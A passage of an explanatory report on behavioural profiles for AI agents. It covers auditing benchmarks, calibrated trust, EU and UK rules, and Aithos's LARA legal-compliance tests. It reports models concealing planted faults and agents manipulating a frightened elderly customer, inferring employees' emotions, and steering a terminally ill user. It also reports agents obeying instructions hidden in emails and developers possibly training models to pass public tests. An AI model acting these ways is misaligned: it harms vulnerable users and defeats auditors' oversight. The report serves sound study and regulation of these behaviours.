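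Wang and colleagues found that planted behaviour can also make interpretability look worse than it is, because careless training damages a model. They re-examined 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models with the logit lens, a method that translates activations directly into likely words. It worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). They also found that many of the models in *Pando* had become worse at conversation and natural reasoning, which may have affected its comparison of methods. Because planted behaviour can bias results in either direction, no single correction would turn them into estimates for natural behaviour.

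Planting a behaviour in a model can also help black-box tools find it. In AuditBench, assisted text completion succeeded 86.6% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against admitting it. A model in plain-text mode may reproduce something like those documents, but there might be no such documents for a fault that arose by accident.

AuditBench is also limited because every target has something to find and the auditor knows it. The auditor gets ten guesses and never has to conclude that a model has no faults, so the success rates don't measure false alarms. False alarms could be the larger problem in a real audit, especially with a tool like honesty steering, which makes models confess to faults they don't have.

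### Testing a trait profile

None of these studies gave its auditor or predictor a trait profile like those from *AgentHabit* or A-B-D. The behavioural methods that did well were reading transcripts, trying unusual prompts and making controlled edits, all of which show how one model behaves in a specific situation. A profile summarises behaviour across many situations. It would probably have added little to CHIVE, since an agent's general caution has no obvious bearing on whether it misreads a function called randomNum.

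It might do better in an audit. A profile based on everyday tasks would probably show that a model flatters its users, because the behaviour is so common. It would miss the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers unless some of the tasks came from people who said they worked there.

In a fair test, researchers would first observe agents that nobody has tampered with under ordinary conditions. Several predictors would then forecast how often each agent breaks a rule under new conditions, such as a tight deadline or different tools. One predictor would see only the agent's past runs, another would see the runs and the agent's profile, and a third would see the runs and readings of the agent's activations. The researchers could then run the agents under the new conditions and compare the results with the forecasts. They should also include the simplest forecast, that nothing will change,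 since OpenAI's simulation failed to beat it for GPT-5.4.

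## What could the public and regulators do with a profile?

Even an accurate profile is useful only if it helps people decide when to rely on an agent. In *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review of research on how people use automated machines, John Lee and Katrina See call trust *calibrated* when it matches what the machine can do. When trust is too high or too low, people use the machine where it fails or ignore it where it would have helped.

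Lee and See also describe the *resolution* of trust, which is how closely trust follows differences in a machine's capability. Agent B in the earlier invoice example paid 80% of invoices correctly, but nearly all its errors were on foreign ones. A company that gave B an 80% chance of being right on every invoice would be well calibrated on average, but it would trust B far too much with foreign invoices and too little with the rest. A profile therefore has to show when an agent is reliable, as well as how reliable it is overall.

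### How well people predict AI systems

In *Human control redressed*, Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can predict an AI as well as they can predict another person. In Zurich, 119 students played 30 rounds of a video game in which the player lands a spaceship between two flags. They then watched the first half to three quarters of 20 landings by an AI and 20 by a human player, and guessed whether each would succeed. The AI was a small neural network that had learned the game by trial and error. The researchers chose recordings in which the AI and the human succeeded equally often.

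The students were right about roughly 67% of the human's landings but only 58% of the AI's, whether or not they knew who was flying. The AI was probably harder to predict because it flew in an unfamiliar way. People usually steady the ship above the landing pad and then descend, while the AI tended to come down outside the flags and slide across the ground. Yet the students thought they had predicted both equally well. Those who were better at the game were more confident in their predictions but no more accurate.

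About 60% of the recorded landings succeeded, so someone who always guessed "success" would have predicted the AI's landings slightly more accurately than the students did. Knowing the AI's overall record would have helped at least as much as watching it fly. This is encouraging for profiles, although the students got no feedback between guesses and so couldn't learn the AI's habits.

People also misjudge language models. In *Do Large Language Models Perform as Expected?* (2024), Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan collected about 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of how people generalise from a model's answer to one question to its performance on another. A program could predict how people generalised, but the models' abilities often didn't match people's expectations. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones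 on the questions people chose to give them. People who see a model answer hard questions well are more inclined to trust it with others, including some it gets wrong.

Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, notes that people who delegate work normally rely on signs of uncertainty, such as a colleague saying "I don't know", hedging, or asking for help. AI systems tend to write equally fluently whether or not they have good grounds for an answer. A written record of where an agent fails could partly make up for this.

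It is less clear which kind of information helps people most. The study by Cohen, Kraus and colleagues suggests, though not conclusively, that an estimate of the AI's chance of being right helps people more than a fluent explanation does. Neither that study nor the two above gave people a behavioural profile, so the evidence that one would help is still indirect.

A profile could help many people. According to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026), four in five less-experienced British investors aged 18 to 40 have used AI to help with investing, but only 40% of consumers realise that they have no recourse if they act on financial advice from a general-purpose model. A profile for the public should also state who is responsible when something goes wrong, because even a perfect forecast of the agent's conduct wouldn't show consumers whether they have recourse.

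### What evidence current rules require

Regulators can demand evidence that the public never sees, such as test results, logs, explanations of decisions or access to a model's internals. Under the EU AI Act, the heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess whether someone is creditworthy but not those that trade shares. Developers must test these high-risk systems, state how accurate they are and design them to keep logs automatically. Anyone significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of its main elements and the AI's role in it.

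Under the EU AI Act, an outside body that certifies a high-risk system can obtain the trained model and its parameters only if other reasonable ways of checking have proved insufficient. According to AiActs' *Instant EU AI Act Compliance Tool*, the main duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

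Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties, which they can meet by following a code of practice that the EU published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to consider a model's propensities as well as its capabilities when they look for serious risks. The code's examples of propensities include deception, collusion with other AI systems and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for legal duties. This is probably the closest that current European rules come to requiring a behavioural profile.

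Four British regulators work together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) is a discussion paper, not policy, but it sets out what existing law requires. Companies whose agents use personal data should keep traceable logs and be able to give explanations to the people concerned. The paper also recommends "observability", which it defines as understanding what is happening inside a system by examining its outputs, including logs, reasoning steps and records of which agent did what.

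This is behavioural evidence, despite the reference to what happens inside, and an agent's written reasoning can leave out what decided its answer. Some companies told the DRCF that monitoring every step of several agents working together is impractical. They would prefer regulators to focus on outputs and outcomes.

Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), already takes a similar approach. It has no special rules for AI and relies mainly on its Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for their customers. In October 2026 it published examples of good and poor practice. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports that the FCA is concerned about firms that explain how a model works without demonstrating good outcomes. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026), the FCA wants firms to test outcomes for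 different kinds of consumer and to be able to explain decisions. The FCA found that some firms had no formal process for testing and approving their uses of AI, which left gaps in the records an auditor would need.

The 20 case studies in the publication are illustrative, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) points out, so they don't set a standard that a profile could meet. The FCA's later guidance is more specific about agents. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that firms should be able to show how much autonomy their systems have, what risks they create and which controls they need, including in stressful conditions. A conditional profile would be a natural way to present part of this evidence.

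These expectations already affect many firms. In a Bank of England and FCA survey, 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026).

The FCA also plans to extend incident reporting to significant AI failures and near-misses. These reports could supply the evidence that profiles lack most, because many firms together see far more runs than one developer can test. They would still omit any failure that nobody noticed. In the FCA's live-testing programme (FCA, 2026), firms such as Barclays and UBS try out AI applications with help from Advai, an AI-testing company. A regulator could also use a programme like this to compare an agent's profile with its conduct in real use.

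The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together the world's market regulators, published a toolkit for supervising AI in May 2026. The toolkit covers agents but is not binding, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026). Two of its points bear on profiles, according to a summary on Mondaq. IOSCO warns that unintended behaviour may be harder to spot and explain when systems are hard to interpret. It also accepts that nobody can fully anticipate how generative AI will behave before deployment, so testing has to continue afterwards.

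IOSCO sorts systems by how much control people keep. Some systems only make recommendations, some act only if a person approves, some act unless a person objects, and some act without human involvement. An agent that buys shares and tells its client afterwards is close to the last kind. A tendency to sell in a panic is much more dangerous in such an agent than in a system that only makes recommendations, so a profile should state how much control people keep.

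Most of the evidence in these European, British and international texts comes from outside the model. A profile could supply many of the test results, but it couldn't replace logs, which record what an agent did on a particular day, or an explanation of why a bank refused a particular applicant.

### Testing agents against EU law

The Aithos Research Foundation, a Dutch non-profit, has produced something like a profile that a regulator could read. In 2026, it tested whether agents would break European law to complete a task. Its tool, LARA, has ten scenarios, each built around one legal provision. Six are based on the AI Act and four on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

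In each run, the agent has ordinary office tools, such as email and customer records, and a task that it can't complete lawfully. Another AI plays the user, simulates the tools and steers the conversation towards a violation. Three AI judges read the whole conversation and the text of the law, and decide whether the agent complied. Human reviewers, including lawyers, checked the verdicts and corrected them where necessary. Aithos ran the scenarios more than 3,000 times with 12 models.

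In one scenario, an elderly customer is worried by routine notifications about her device, and the agent has been told to try to sell upgrades to everyone. All the models used her worries to press for a sale. In another, a team leader asks how engaged the employees seem from their messages, which Aithos counts as a banned attempt to infer emotions at work. No model passed either scenario in any run. Aithos's forum post about the tests adds a finance example in which GPT-5.4 led a terminally ill user to believe that a 30-year annuity was the best place for their savings, although it would leave nothing to their heirs.

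The table combines average scores from Aithos and from a report by Raconteur.

| Model | Runs that complied with the law |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38% |
| Mistral's model | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7% |

A regulator would learn more from the individual scenarios than from these averages. Opus 4.7 scored zero in two of the ten scenarios, so if all ten count equally, it must have averaged 67.5% in the other eight to reach its overall 54%. In one of those eight, a financial company had told the agent never to reveal which partners receive customers' data, and Opus 4.7 gave way in only 8% of runs. A regulator worried about sales to elderly people needs to know that Opus 4.7 scored zero in that scenario, which the overall average doesn't show.

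The results for single scenarios are also less precise than the averages. With about 25 runs for each model in each scenario, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points. Three of the tested models also served as the judges, which could have biased the verdicts. This probably made little difference, because the AI judgements matched the human ones 96.7% of the time.

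A more important limitation, which Aithos acknowledges, is that the scores don't measure how often agents break the law in practice. Every task required a violation, nobody had told the agents to obey the law, and the AI that played the user could read the agent's private reasoning and adapt its pressure. The test therefore measures resistance to an unlawful task. If one real task in 1,000 couldn't be done lawfully, an agent that broke the law in 46% of such cases would do so for this reason about once in 2,200 tasks. Nobody knows the real share of such tasks, and it surely differs between a dentist's booking service and a company that sells to vulnerable pensioners.

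The test also doesn't show how much an instruction to follow the law would help. Aithos plans to compare different instructions, and the answer may vary between models, as the effect of OpenAI's confirmation policy did. Kevin Schawinski told Raconteur that the failure lies in deploying a model without controls, not in the model. His company sells software for governing AI, so he has a commercial interest in this view, but it is partly right. In several scenarios, the company that deployed the agent gave the unlawful instruction, and according to Aithos that company is also the one liable. But the team leader's request came from a user, and a company can't anticipate everything its employees will ask for.

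A regulator could still use the results to decide what to inspect first. If every model exploits a frightened customer when its instructions reward sales, companies that give sales targets to agents deserve early attention, whichever model they use. The results also go out of date quickly. MolTrust (2026) reported that by 8 June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led the public ranking with 63%.

### The legal case for interpretability

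A regulator who knows how often an agent breaks the law may still want to know why it made a particular decision. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) argues that it could eventually be easier to find out why an AI made a decision than why a human official did. The article is about American government agencies, which reported 3,611 uses of AI in their latest inventory, 445 of them "high-impact".

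Caputo starts from an old problem, which is that governments need experts to deal with complicated technology, but courts, legislators and the public struggle to judge the experts' decisions. American law responded by making agencies keep records and give reasons, so judges who couldn't assess the science could at least check the procedure. This process has become slow and expensive. The government took three years to revise a single number, its limit for fine particles in the air, and officials had to process 700,000 comments.

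Caputo suggests that advances in interpretability and related fields may one day allow courts to review the substance of decisions in ways that are impossible with human administrators. A judge can read an official's stated reasons but can't look inside the official's head to see whether they were the real ones. If a tool could reliably show which considerations led a model to refuse someone a benefit, a court could check whether those considerations were lawful.

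Caputo calls this possibility "more speculative" than the rest of the proposal, and the evidence so far supports that caution. Activation readings didn't help in the CHIVE tests, and explanations from natural-language autoencoders are often wrong in their details. Such explanations could be especially misleading in court because they read like testimony. Investigators might use them to find leads, but a court shouldn't yet treat them as proof of a motive.

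Courts could already order an agency to rerun its model with one fact changed, such as the applicant's nationality, as in the earlier loan example. This requires no access to activations, but the agency must have kept the model, instructions and data it originally used.

Caputo's more immediate proposals would help with that. Agencies would keep a dossier on each AI system, recording its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. A new rule would specify when a model update is important enough to require a new public procedure. Courts would give more weight to decisions by agencies that had audited their AI against set standards. All three proposals can work with behavioural evidence, and the dossier would contain much of what a good profile needs.

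### What a usable profile would state

Dykstra, who writes about computer security, assumes that nobody will fully understand agents and lists six conditions that make partial understanding good enough to hold someone to account: a limited scope with stated assumptions, evidence that others can inspect, a responsible person, a record of what remains unknown, a way to act on the information, and regular updates. These conditions fit behavioural profiles well. The table applies them to an imaginary trading agent.

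| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and harness | Model version 4.2 with the broker's instructions of 1 November; can trade shares but can't borrow or withdraw money |
| Human control | Trades without approval and notifies the client afterwards |
| Behaviour in a falling market | Sold more than half the shares in 132 of 600 simulated crashes (22%; range 19–25%) |
| The same, after a worried message from the client | 90 of 200 crashes (45%; range 38–52%) |
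| Failures never observed | No order above the client's limit in 3,000 runs, so the rate could still be 1 in 1,000 |
| Conditions not tested | False news reports; a closed stock exchange |
| Accuracy of earlier profiles | Real rates typically differed from the forecast by a factor of 1.6 |
| Expiry | 1 March 2027, or any change to the model, instructions or tools |
| Checked by | An outside auditor, paid by the broker, who repeated 10% of the tests and added new ones |
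| Responsible for losses and complaints | The broker |

The profile reports how often the agent did something in stated conditions. Chia's proposal would have given clients a label such as "prudent", which readers could interpret in different ways. A client can also use the two rows on falling markets, which show that sending a worried message makes the agent much more likely to sell.

The ranges beside the percentages cover only chance variation between runs, not the error that comes from real crashes differing from the simulated ones. The accuracy of earlier profiles gives a better idea of the total error. If forecasts are typically wrong by a factor of 1.6, the 22% could easily turn out to be 14% or 35%. Developers can calculate the typical error only by comparing their forecasts with what happened, as OpenAI has done for its chat models.

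An expiry date alone isn't enough, because a small change to the harness can make a profile wrong, as the renamed tools in PropensityBench showed. But if every change of wording cancelled the profile, companies would either stop improving their agents or ignore the rule. A sensible compromise would be to run a short set of standard tests after each change and require a full new profile only if the results shifted by more than an agreed amount. The FCA seems to have something similar in mind when it calls for what The Paypers describes as "continuous, conditional assurance" of agents.

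Whoever checks the profile should be able to run the agent and choose some of the tests. Someone also has to decide how much to publish. LARA's scenarios and transcripts are public, so anyone can inspect them and dispute a verdict, but a developer could also train a model to pass those ten scenarios without making it more law-abiding elsewhere. An auditor can reduce this problem by keeping some tests secret and replacing them regularly. Some results may also need to stay secret, because a finding that an agent accepts false claims of permission in 20% of cases would help fraudsters as well as careful customers. Regulators could receive these details while the public version describes the weakness in general terms.

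Companies could also use profiles in contracts. A law firm's commentary on Mondaq notes that in most agreements for buying AI, the seller still promises that the system will behave as specified, which is hard to guarantee with today's models. A seller could instead promise that a certain failure will stay below a stated rate in the tested conditions, and pay compensation if it doesn't. The buyer would need logs to prove a breach.

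Firms that deal with other people's agents need to know which agent they are dealing with and what it is allowed to do. Several companies told the DRCF that they support "Know Your Agent" systems, which would verify an agent's identity and permissions. Such a system could also point to the agent's current profile. A bank that receives a payment order from a customer's agent could then see that the agent is prone to following instructions hidden in emails, and ask the customer to confirm a large payment.

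Publishers should also test a profile on its readers. Researchers could describe a series of situations to two groups of people, give the profile to only one group, and ask both what the agent will do. If the group with the profile doesn't make better predictions, the profile isn't helping them, however accurate it is. Researchers should also ask how confident people are, because a profile that raised confidence without improving predictions would make trust worse calibrated. Firms can do this kind of testing on a small scale. One of the FCA's examples of good practice is a company that used AI to reword its replies to complaints and tried the new wording on a sample of consumers before using it.
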